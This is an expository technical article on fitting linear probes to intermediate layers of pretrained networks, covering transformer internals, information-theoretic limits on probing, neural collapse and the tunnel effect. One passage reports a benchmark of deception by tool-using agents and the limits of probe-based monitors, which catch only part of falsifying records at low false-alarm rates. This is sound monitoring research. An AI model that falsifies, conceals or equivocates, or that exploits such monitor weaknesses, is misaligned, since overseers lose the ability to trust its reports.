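# Using Intermediate Layers of Pretrained Models for Adaptation and for Detecting Latent Features

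## Layers, frozen features and probes

A pretrained neural network has already been trained on a large general dataset, such as web text or a million labelled photographs. It computes its output in a series of layers, each of which turns the vectors (lists of numbers) from the previous layer into new ones. Most users look only at the final output. Suppose a shop has a pretrained language model and 300 customer messages that its staff have marked as complaints or ordinary messages, and it wants software to sort the rest. It can run the 300 messages through the unchanged model, collect the vectors from one layer and fit a small classifier to them. The model may have 36 layers to choose from. The final layer is the default, largely by habit, but an intermediate layer (one between the input and the final layer) might work better.

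Safety researchers also fit a small classifier to the vectors of one layer and have to choose which layer to use, but their purpose is different. They want to find out whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, encode something the answer leaves out, for instance that a statement in it is false.

### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. To illustrate what can be read inside one, this section uses gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, and the message "The parcel arrived on Monday, empty." The model has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

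A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 201,000 entries. Suppose it produces eight tokens, six words and two punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector of 2,880 numbers for each token. These eight vectors start the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every later module adds its output. Older models also add a vector for the token's position at this point. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes this step for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector.

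Each layer, or block, then contains two modules. The attention module moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, and adds a weighted mix of their transformed vectors to the stream. The feedforward module works on each token separately. A normalisation step rescales the input of each module, because the stream is a growing sum and its vectors tend to get longer with depth. In the now common "pre-norm" layout only the copy that enters the module gets rescaled, while the stream itself runs on untouched. Writing h_l for a token's vector after layer l, the next layer computes

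a_(l+1) = Attention(Norm1(h_l))

m_(l+1) = Feedforward(Norm2(h_l + a_(l+1)))

h_(l+1) = h_l + a_(l+1) + m_(l+1)

where attention also takes in the vectors of the earlier tokens. Layer l+1 therefore adds a_(l+1) + m_(l+1) and replaces nothing. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) writes the same thing without recursion: the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus every attention and feedforward output so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one module writes there stays available to later modules unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns each token's vector into one score for every entry in the vocabulary, and those scores are the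 model's prediction of the next token.

Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector for "arrived" contains no information from the later word "empty" at any layer.

"Layer 20" is still an ambiguous address. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, list eight points in a pre-norm block where one can read a vector:

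- the output of the first normalisation, of the attention module, and of the addition that follows it;
- the output of the second normalisation;
- inside the feedforward module, the output of its first linear map, of its activation function, and of its second linear map;
- the residual stream after the final addition, which is what people usually mean by "the layer".

The two points in the middle of the feedforward module generally give vectors with more entries than the other points do. A 36-layer model with ordinary feedforward modules would have 288 places to read vectors from, which is a lot to choose from with only 300 labelled messages.

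Some recent models use several parallel streams instead of one. In DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek (2026) updates them with the rule X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l), where X_l stacks the streams, A_l merges them into one input for the layer F_l, C_l spreads the layer's output back over them, and B_l mixes the streams. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of this design, points out that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not carry over directly. Anyone probing such a model has to decide whether to join the streams, average them or pick one.

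### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on frozen features, meaning a pretrained model's activations, used as inputs while the model's own weights stay fixed. The usual choice is a linear probe:

p = softmax(W h + b)

The vector h comes from the chosen layer. W has one row of weights for each class, and b has one offset for each class, so W h + b gives one score per class. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. With two classes, the formula simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, and a threshold on p gives the decision. For the shop, with a vector of 2,880 numbers, the probe has to learn 2,880 weights and one offset, or 2,881 numbers in total.

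Training picks the weights that minimise the logistic loss over the N labelled examples, with y_i = 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ]

The loss is about 0.1 when the probe gives a real complaint a score of 0.9, and 4.6 when it gives one a score of 0.01, so confident mistakes dominate. The loss is convex in the weights, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. This is a large part of the appeal, because a difference in probe performance between two layers then reflects their features rather than a lucky or unlucky training run.

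With 2,881 free parameters and 300 examples, a linear rule can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they were assigned by coin toss. Its training score can therefore reflect chance, and only its score on messages held out of training is informative.

The method in this form goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio blocked the probe's training signal from reaching the network, so training the probe did not change the network. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces the idea further back, to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

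Alain and Bengio's best-known result comes from probes trained at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Each probe predicted those same classes. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of validation images wrong. The error was 94% after the first residual block and 31% after the sixteenth and last, and it rose only once in between, by one percentage point. No layer can hold more information about the image than the layer that feeds it, so the falling error reflects an increase in accessible information, the part that a given kind of probe can extract with the data available.

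The networks in this result were trained for a single task and probed for that same task. Training directly optimizes the last layer so that a linear classifier can read the classes from it, and Alain and Bengio regard the steady improvement across the earlier layers as a by-product. Their result gives little reason to expect the same curve when the shop probes a next-token predictor for complaints.

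They also probed a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, before training it. Test error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a deeper layer, even though the network's weights were random. A good probe score therefore does not prove that the network *learned* the property, so Belinkov lists a randomised copy of the network among the baselines that a study can report.

*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) gives two reasons to use a linear probe even when a larger one might score higher. A larger probe needs more labelled data, and it may learn the task on its own, in which case its accuracy is no longer evidence about the representation. Belinkov describes checking for this by also training the probe on randomly assigned labels. The gap in accuracy between real and random labels tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones, and a small gap suggests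 memorisation.

### Readouts, and what a score belongs to

The formula takes one vector, but the model produces eight for the shop's message at every layer. A readout is the rule that turns them into one. Common readouts average the token vectors, take the last token's vector, or take the vector of a special summary token if the model has one. Attentive readouts learn from the labelled data how to weight the average. They often perform better, but they make the whole classifier nonlinear and add parameters to fit.

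Neither averaging the token vectors nor using only the last one is right in general. In "The parcel arrived on Monday, empty." the complaint is in the last word. An average over all eight tokens includes six vectors that the model computed without access to that word. The last token's vector can contain information from the whole message, but the model also uses it to predict the next token.

Small decisions inside a readout can matter as much. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, puts a marker token at the start of every text. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) found that this token's vector peaks at 310 times the usual size. In a plain average over 100 tokens, it would outweigh the other 99 together by more than three to one. The paper's index of how many distinct states the residual stream passes through was 24% below a theoretical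 reference value with the marker in the average, and 41% below without it. Odonnat and colleagues exclude all such special tokens before averaging.

Early layers of the image network Inception v3 produce a few million numbers per image, so Alain and Bengio kept a random 1,000 at each probing point. For ResNet-50, they instead averaged the features over the height and width of the image.

A claim such as "layer 20 encodes complaints" is shorthand for a result obtained with a particular layer, module, readout and training set. Changing the module, readout or training set can change which layer looks best. Belinkov formalizes this dependence by writing probe performance as a function of the probe, the labelled probing data, the original model and the data used to train that model. He also asks how to interpret a score of 87.8. Judging whether it is high requires knowing what a majority guess,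 an untrained network or a dedicated model would score on the same data. Even a high score shows only a correlation between the vectors and the property. Testing whether the model uses that property to produce its output requires experiments that change the activations.

### Probing the last layer against fine-tuning

The main alternative to a probe is fine-tuning, which trains all the model's pretrained weights on the new task along with a new output layer. Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) describe the trade-offs between the two in *Head2Toe*.

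A last-layer probe trains only the new output layer, which for the shop has 2,881 parameters and takes up about 12 kilobytes. Fine-tuning trains the whole model, so each new task needs its own copy, which for gpt-oss-120b is another 60.8 GiB at the size of the released file. Fine-tuning also takes more computation, because it runs examples forwards and backwards through the whole network at every training step. A frozen model's features never change, so each example needs only one forward pass, and the probe can then train on features stored on disk. Alain and Bengio processed about 100 images a second when they ran ResNet-50 each time and about 6,000 when they read stored features.

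That single forward pass already computes all the intermediate layers. Saving one averaged vector from each of 36 layers for 1,000 messages takes roughly 200 megabytes at two bytes per number, so trying other layers takes little extra storage or compute once the model has run. Labels for choosing between the layers are scarcer.

Fine-tuning buys accuracy for its price. Evci and colleagues report that it usually beats a last-layer probe, even when labelled data is scarce.

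### Adaptation and detection

Evci and colleagues' experiments are a good example of few-shot adaptation, fitting a pretrained model to a new task with few labelled examples. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and tested them on VTAB-1k, a set of 19 image classification tasks with 1,000 training examples each. The tasks have between 2 and 397 classes, so the one with the most classes has about two and a half examples per class. Some tasks use ordinary photographs, and others use images from specialised cameras or computer-rendered scenes. With ResNet-50, the last-layer probe did about as well as fine-tuning on the tasks most like ImageNet, but worse on the tasks least like it.

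The other use is detecting a latent feature, a property encoded in a model's activations that may not show in its output. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in language models that use tools, replayed records of agents at work through GLM-4.7-Flash and applied linear probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation to the activations at layer 27. On records from Google's Gemini, the falsification probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

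The probe is less useful for oversight than its AUROC suggests, because AUROC measures ranking across all thresholds, while an overseer has to choose one and handle the false alarms it produces. With the threshold set for a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying records, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Over 10,000 neutral turns, those rates mean about 200 and 100 false alarms respectively. The probe is also limited because its activations came from GLM reading a record of what Gemini did. It therefore detects how GLM represents Gemini's visible conduct and cannot show what Gemini represented when it acted.

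Adaptation and detection both use a frozen model, labelled examples and a choice of layer, but they can differ in which labelled examples are available. The shop's 300 messages are a sample of the messages it will have to sort, and it can set some aside to compare layers. An overseer who worries that a model will lie without being told to may have no recorded instance of that. The overseer then has to use substitutes, such as false statements that researchers told the model to write, and the detector has to work across a distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is used on. The chosen layer also has to work across that shift, and without real cases to hold out, the overseer cannot check this directly.

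## Whether later layers lose information that earlier layers held

When a probe scores higher on an intermediate layer than on the last one, the layers in between may have lost information in one of three senses. A later layer may destroy the information, so that a complaint and an ordinary message end up with the same vector and no method could tell them apart. It may keep the information in a form that a simple probe cannot extract, however many labelled examples it is trained on. Or it may keep the information in a form that the probe can extract, but only with more labelled examples than the user has.

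If a later layer has lost the information, the user has to go back to an earlier layer. If the information is still there but hard to extract, a stronger probe or more labels might be enough. Papers often don't distinguish these cases. Evci and colleagues, for instance, write that later layers discard useful information, but they measured classifier accuracy, which can fall in either case. They also infer from the success of fine-tuning with few labels that the needed features already exist somewhere in the pretrained network.

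### A ceiling on total information

The mutual information between a label Y and a vector h is

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before observing h, and H(Y | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of the shop's messages are complaints, H(Y) is 1 bit, and a vector that determines whether a message is a complaint has 1 bit of mutual information with the label. The definition doesn't limit how much computation it may take to extract the label from h.

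For the last layer L and an earlier layer l, the data processing inequality is

I(Y; h_L) ≤ I(Y; h_l)

on the condition that the network computes h_L from h_l alone. Anyone who has h_l could run the remaining layers and obtain h_L, so h_L cannot add anything about the label. The inequality allows a loss without implying that one occurs. If someone could reverse the later layers' computation, the two sides are equal.

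In a transformer, the condition holds for the vectors of all tokens together but not for a single token's vector, because attention brings in information from other tokens. In "The parcel arrived on Monday, empty." the vector for the final full stop starts out as the vocabulary entry for a full stop, which is the same in every message and so holds no information about the complaint. Later layers can move information from "empty" into that vector without violating the inequality.

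The condition also fails for most readouts, because a readout from a later layer usually can't be computed from the same readout at an earlier layer. For example, the average token vector at layer 20 is not enough to compute the average at layer 30. The output of a single feedforward module is not enough either, since the residual stream carries other information past it. Most probes use a readout, so the inequality rarely constrains the layer comparisons that users run.

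### Different prompts get different vectors

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, language models almost surely do not lose information. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. It requires a finite vocabulary, a finite maximum prompt length, at least one attention head in each block, and components that are all real-analytic, meaning that near any point a convergent power series describes them. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, any two different prompts have different last-token vectors at the final layer, which means the map from prompts to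 these vectors is injective.

The proof starts from two prompts s and s' and treats the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the weights θ:

d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s'; θ)‖²

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, so finding one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that they collide only on a set of volume zero. If the prompts first differ at an early token, for example, one attention head can attend almost entirely to that token and copy it into the last position. Random initialisation therefore has probability zero of choosing weights at which the two prompts collide, and because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero. A gradient step cannot map a region of weights with positive volume onto a set of volume zero, so training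 also has probability zero of ending at a collision.

The last vector therefore determines the prompt and every label that depends only on the prompt, so the later layers lose no information about the prompt in this idealised setting.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, compared the last-token vectors of all pairs (about 5 billion), and found no collisions in any model or layer. For a harder test on two models, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

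The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the result to every layer and calculated how much rounding it tolerates. If the closest two vectors for a set of prompts are a distance m apart and each has d entries, rounding every entry to a grid with spacing below m/√d cannot merge any of them. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, storing the activations with 8 bits per number produced no collisions. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, which changes the network slightly and leaves its activations finely graded. Rounding the activations themselves merges vectors that were already close.

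Some other gaps matter less for language models than for image models. The proof requires smooth activation functions, and all 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use them. But the survey covered only activation functions, and some of the models, including gpt-oss, send each token to a few of many feedforward sub-networks. This hard selection is not real-analytic. The theorem does not apply to ResNet-50, which takes images instead of token sequences and uses ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. Nikolaou and colleagues call the extension to vision transformers an open problem.

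### Why an invertible vector can be hard to read

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails. This is right within the theorem's assumptions, but it is of limited use to the shop because the theorem guarantees only that some function from vectors to labels exists. In the worst case, that function is a lookup table of every possible prompt, which would have about 3 × 10^42 rows for eight-token messages and a vocabulary of 201,000. The theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights, so injectivity cannot explain why a pretrained model's features are good.

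SIPIT, the algorithm in the same paper, recovers the prompt faster but needs the vectors of all tokens at one layer, along with the model's weights. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector, then keeps that token fixed and moves on to the second. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds, while trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient method that uses only the last token's vector.

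In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a text from its last token's vector at the last layer. With three pretrained models of up to about a billion parameters, the decoder got 35–40% of the tokens right in 16-token texts, but only 5–6% in 512-token texts. With a small untrained transformer, it got 4.7% right on the longer texts. Badger concludes that the vectors contain little information about the input.

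That conclusion seems too strong if "information" means the total amount. The same paper acknowledges that language models are invertible over practically any finite dataset, and it counts a vector as a good memory only if a decoder can learn to invert it within about 24 hours on one H100 processor. The figures are better read as measuring how much information one type of decoder can learn to recover with one computing budget. They may also be somewhat low, because when Badger tested the procedure on a transformer trained specifically to reproduce its input, a new decoder recovered 33.5% of the tokens, while the network's original decoder recovered 43.3%.

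### Measuring accessible information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built the reader's limits into the definition. They start from a family V of prediction rules that the user is able to apply, such as all linear probes. Each rule f takes an input x and gives a probability f[x](y) to every label y. The remaining uncertainty is the average loss of the best rule in the family (strictly, the lowest value that its rules can approach):

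H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[ −log f[X](Y) ]

Predictive V-information is the improvement over having no input at all, which they write as ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

For linear probes, the expression inside the minimum is the logistic loss from the previous section, averaged over all the messages the shop could receive. I_V is then how much lower the best linear probe's loss is than the loss of a constant guess at the base rate. If V contains every function, I_V equals the ordinary mutual information.

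Unlike mutual information, I_V can increase when a network computes something. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text does, but a text classifier can do almost nothing with it before decryption. For a numerical example, let a and b be independent coin flips, each plus or minus 1, and let the label be their product ab. The best linear probe on (a, b) has the same logistic loss as guessing, so I_V is 0 bits. If the next layer outputs (a, b, ab), a linear probe can read the label and I_V is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit at both layers. The steady fall in probe error through ResNet-50 reflects this kind of increase in I_V.

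Computation can also lower I_V without destroying any information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding of Y can have high mutual information with Y but low usable information.

V-information assumes the best rule in the family, and the shop has to find a good one from 300 examples. Xu and colleagues bound the resulting error. With N examples, the estimate of I_V is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, within

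4 R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

of its true value. B limits the size of the log-probabilities, and R_N measures how well the family can fit random noise, so it is larger for more flexible probes. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, which means that halving the bound takes about four times as many labels. A layer can therefore have high I_V for linear probes and still give a poor probe at N = 300.

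### A feature at one hundredth of its size

Residual connections help preserve features because each module only adds to the residual stream, but a later module can still cancel what an earlier one added. Suppose a token's vector at some layer is (a, b), with each entry plus or minus 1. If a later module adds (0, −b), this vector becomes (a, 0) and no longer contains b. An ordinary residual layer, h + f(h), does not prevent this, since f(h) could equal −h. Von Strauss mentions reversible residual networks as a design that is invertible by construction.

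The injectivity theorem rules out perfect erasure of any difference between prompts in the last-token vector as a whole, but it allows nearly perfect erasure. If the module adds (0, −0.99b) to (a, b), the final layer has (a, 0.01b). The map is still invertible, because multiplying the second entry by 100 restores b.

If random reading noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each entry, b at the earlier layer lies ten standard deviations from zero, so its sign is almost never misread. At the final layer b lies only a tenth of a standard deviation from zero, and its sign is read correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rounding can be worse than noise. On a scale from −1 to 1, von Strauss's 4-bit grid has steps of 0.133, so 0.01 and −0.01 both become 0 and b cannot be recovered. At 8 bits the steps are 0.008 and the two values stay distinct.

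Without noise, a linear probe can still read b perfectly from the final layer, but it needs a weight 100 times larger than before. Probe training commonly penalizes squared weights to limit overfitting, and that penalty is 10,000 times larger for the same output.

The penalty on the probe's weights makes the number of labels matter. Suppose that the label is b, the shop has 300 labelled examples, and the probe minimises its average loss plus 0.01 times the sum of squared weights, with no offset. In a random sample of that size, a and b typically have a chance correlation of about 0.06. At the final layer, the best penalised probe's score is influenced by a at about 0.11 and by b at 0.0025. The probe therefore follows a, which is unrelated to the label, and gets about half of new messages right. At the earlier layer, b has an influence of about 2.8 and the probe is always right. With the same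 penalty, a probe at the final layer would need roughly half a million labels before the influence of b typically exceeded that of a.

Dividing each entry by its standard deviation before training would fix this toy case. It is less reliable in a real residual stream, where a faint feature can be spread over many entries that larger features dominate.

### What each kind of experiment can test

A drop in probe accuracy from one layer to the next does not show that information was destroyed, because the probe on (a, 0.01b) produces such a drop even though b is still present. The same caution applies to the tunnel effect, a decline in probe accuracy through the later layers of some networks. *Where meaning lives* (2026) reports a decline for properties of word meaning that psycholinguists measure. In decoder models, the last fifth of the layers contained the best-scoring layer in only 0.52%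 of cases, and R², the share of variance that the probe explains, was 0.051 lower there on average. In encoder models, where tokens attend in both directions, the last fifth contained the best layer in about 30% of cases. The paper describes this as a difference in accessible information, which is the most that such probes can show.

Comparing separate probes on two layers can also hide information that the deeper layer adds. A deep layer may lose some information about the original word while adding information about the context, and its probe score reflects both changes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes how Hewitt and colleagues addressed this in 2021. They trained one probe on the initial word vectors and another on those vectors joined to the deep layer's. The difference between the two scores measures what the deep layer adds, and it was larger than separate probes had suggested.

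To check whether the probe is too simple, a researcher can train a more flexible one on the same layer. If it succeeds on held-out data, the information was there, although the probe may have computed the feature itself. To test for a shortage of labels, the researcher has to train the same kind of probe on more labeled examples. If the probe on the later layer then becomes as accurate as the one on the earlier layer, it only needed more labels.

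ElNokrashy, AlKhamissi and Diab (2022) state explicitly in *Depth-Wise Attention (DWAtt)* that useful features may be "buried too deep to be used efficiently in terms of needed samples or steps". They kept RoBERTa-large frozen and trained only the modules they had added to find names in text. With 512 examples, two ways of combining all the model's layers beat two extra transformer layers on top of the last one by 3.7 and 5.3 points of F1, a score that balances missed names against false ones. This fits their claim, but it would fit a lasting loss of access equally well, because the few-shot comparison stops at 512 examples and cannot show whether the last layer would have caught up with more.

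Inversion experiments are informative mainly when they succeed. SIPIT's exact recovery shows that the full set of token vectors preserves the text, while the errors of Badger's decoder could come from the decoder itself rather than from information missing in the vectors. Two inputs with different labels but identical vectors would be direct evidence that information had been destroyed. Neither Nikolaou and colleagues nor von Strauss found any two prompts with identical vectors at full precision.

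## How training narrows what the later layers represent

In the previous section's toy example, a later module shrank a feature to a hundredth of its size. Ordinary training can have the same effect. It adjusts the weights to lower a loss that depends on the last layer's vector only through the network's prediction. Training strengthens features that improve the prediction, but nothing in the loss stops the later layers from shrinking the others.

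How much information the last layer has to keep depends on what the network predicts. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes needs at most log2(10), or about 3.3, bits about each photograph. It computes ten scores, W h + b, from the last layer's output h, and any change to h that doesn't affect the scores doesn't affect the loss.

Next-token prediction requires the model to represent much more, because the target changes at every position and can be any of about 201,000 vocabulary entries in gpt-oss-120b. Whether a customer is complaining affects which words are likely to come next, so a feature for complaints helps. The last layer's vector, however, is used only to predict the next token. Attention at later tokens uses the current token's vectors from every other layer, so an intermediate layer can usefully hold information that won't matter until fifty tokens later.

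Contrastive training needs no labels. The network receives two altered copies of each image, for instance with different crops and colours, and the loss falls when their vectors are close to each other and far from those of other images. The network therefore has to represent differences between individual cats, which training on class labels doesn't require. But features that vary between the two copies raise the loss, so heavy recolouring during training discourages colour features.

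### Copying and freezing layers

Most of the early measurements come from image classifiers. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each set. They then copied the first n layers of the A network into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the new network performed as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general enough for both tasks.

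A lower score could mean that the copied features were specific to A, or that they worked only in combination with the original later layers, which the new network lacked. To separate these causes, Yosinski and colleagues ran a control that kept the task the same, copying the first n layers from the B network and retraining the rest on B. Accuracy still fell when they cut the network after layers 3 to 6, most clearly after layers 4 and 5. Neighbouring layers had co-adapted, and retraining the upper layers alone did not restore that co-adaptation.

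Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly from A to B, but copying all the layers up to layer 4, 5, 6 or 7 clearly reduced performance. Up to layer 5, most of the drop came from broken co-adaptation, meaning that the copied layers were separated from later layers they had been trained to work with. At layers 6 and 7, most of it came from the features being specialized to A. Transfer also got worse when A contained only man-made objects and B only natural ones.

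Layer 8 outputs the class scores, so copying seven layers and training the eighth amounts to a last-layer probe, which reads layer 7 (often called the penultimate layer in papers on image networks). This probe had about 645,000 labelled images, so a shortage of labels probably doesn't explain its poor result. Yosinski and colleagues compared it with a network trained on B, not with linear probes on earlier layers of the A network. Their result therefore shows that layer 7 had become specific to its task, but it doesn't show whether the shop would do better with a linear probe on an earlier layer.

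### Neural collapse

A classifier can keep training after it gets every training image right, because the loss keeps falling as it assigns higher probability to the correct classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this phase in three types of network on seven image datasets. They found neural collapse, in which the last-layer vectors of all training images in a class converge on the class mean. The class means also become equally distant from one another, so the mean for cats ends up about as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for trucks.

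A sketch with two classes shows how the loss can drive this. Suppose that a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and that its last-layer vector has two entries. The entry s is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the entry c is 1 for a dark coat and −1 for a light one. Coat colour is unrelated to species. If the network's score for "cat" is

z = 3s + c

then dark cats score 4 and light cats score 2. Their logistic losses are 0.018 and 0.127, which average 0.073. If the coat had no influence and every cat scored 3, the loss would be only 0.049. The same holds for dogs with the signs reversed.

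Training therefore removes the coat's effect on the score, either by lowering the output layer's weight on c or by shrinking c itself. Once that weight reaches zero, the loss no longer depends on c. Papyan and colleagues also trained with weight decay, a small penalty on squared weights. In this sketch, weight decay would keep shrinking the weights that earlier layers use to compute c.

Late in training, the vectors for dark and light cats might be (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), so a probe trained on few labels would have the same difficulty as in the previous section's example. If the representations collapsed completely, all cats would share one vector, and a probe could predict coat colour no better than chance.

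Papyan and colleagues describe collapse as beneficial. In their experiments, accuracy on test images and robustness to adversarial changes improved as collapse progressed. These improvements are consistent with poor transfer, because the tests used the classes that the network had trained on.

The sketch probably overstates the problem for new photographs. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) confirmed Papyan and colleagues' finding, but they report that collapse failed on test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. A probe has to work on new images, and their vectors may still differ from one another more than the training images' vectors do.

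### The tunnel effect

Neural collapse describes the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) looked for similar compression in earlier layers and proposed that a sufficiently large network splits into two parts during training. The early layers, called the extractor, build features from which a linear probe can predict the classes. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress those features and add little accuracy.

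To find the boundary, they trained a linear probe on every layer to predict the network's original classes. The tunnel starts at the first layer whose probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, or 98% under a stricter rule. They tested fully connected networks (MLPs), VGG networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and CINIC-10, a larger ten-class set.

| Network | Training data | Tunnel start, 95% rule | Tunnel start, 98% rule |
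|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 4 (31% depth) | layer 5 (38%) |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | layer 7 (37%) | layer 7 (37%) |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | layer 8 (42%) | layer 8 (42%) |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | layer 7 (37%) | layer 7 (37%) |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | layer 20 (59%) | layer 29 (85%) |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | layer 29 (85%) | layer 30 (88%) |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | layer 17 (50%) | layer 17 (50%) |

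The tunnel has a sharp boundary in VGG-19, but in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 the boundary shifts by nine layers depending on the rule used to locate it. Which layers of that network count as the tunnel therefore depends more on the definition than the name suggests.

On familiar classes, probe accuracy rises through the extractor and then levels off. To test unfamiliar classes, Masarczyk and colleagues kept the network trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy on these classes usually peaked just before the tunnel and fell inside it. Numerical rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary appreciably, fell as well. In the MLP and VGG-19, it fell to about ten, the number of training classes. Probe accuracy also declined on other image datasets, least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

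One experiment indicates the size of the loss. VGG-19 was trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, after which a new linear classifier was fitted for the first five. The classifier scored 74.4% on the extractor's output, but only 56.1% when the features also passed through the tunnel saved from the first stage.

Tunnel length varied in ways that fit the loss-based account. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, as expected if the last layers keep only what separates the classes. In deeper MLPs, the extractor stayed about the same length and the extra layers became part of the tunnel.

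### How general the tunnel is

All these networks were trained on 32-by-32-pixel images, mostly with ten or 100 classes. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the effect depends on those conditions by training 64 networks, including vision transformers, and fitting 8,604 linear probes. Most of the networks were trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at resolutions from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels.

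They also changed the way of measuring the tunnel. In one network, probe accuracy on the original classes reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, although accuracy on other datasets had started to fall at layer 9. The older rule would have missed the first five layers of the decline. Harun and colleagues instead calculated the share of performance on another dataset that the last layer retains:

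r = 100 × a_p / a_m

Here a_p is the probe accuracy at the last layer and a_m is the highest probe accuracy at any layer. Because a_m is picked as the maximum of many test scores, chance variation lowers r slightly even when there is no real decline.

On average across eight other datasets, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80%, which Harun and colleagues call a strong tunnel. Another 13 had a medium tunnel and 8 had a weak one. The remaining 4 had no tunnel, meaning they retained at least 95%.

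To rank the causes, they fitted a model that predicted r from eight properties of the network and its training, then estimated each property's contribution. The number of training classes mattered most. Increasing it from 10 to 100 while keeping the training set at 10,000 images greatly weakened the tunnel. Adding more images per class had a relatively small effect. Random crops and flips of the training images ranked second, raising average retention from 64% to 78%. Higher resolution also helped, but its effect on retention was small in the paired comparisons.

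Architecture also affected retention. Extending one VGG variant from 11 layers to 17 reduced retention from 89% to 69%. Leaving out two early steps that shrink the image raised retention from 65% to 84% in the low-resolution networks. The choice between a convolutional network and a vision transformer mattered least.

Masarczyk and colleagues attributed the tunnel mainly to overparameterisation, meaning too many weights for the task. Harun and colleagues rank it as a minor factor, although they report a large drop, from 87% to 63%, between a network with about 75 parameters per training image and one with about 168. That comparison can't isolate the effect of parameter count, because it is between an 11-layer VGG and ResNet-34, which is also three times as deep.

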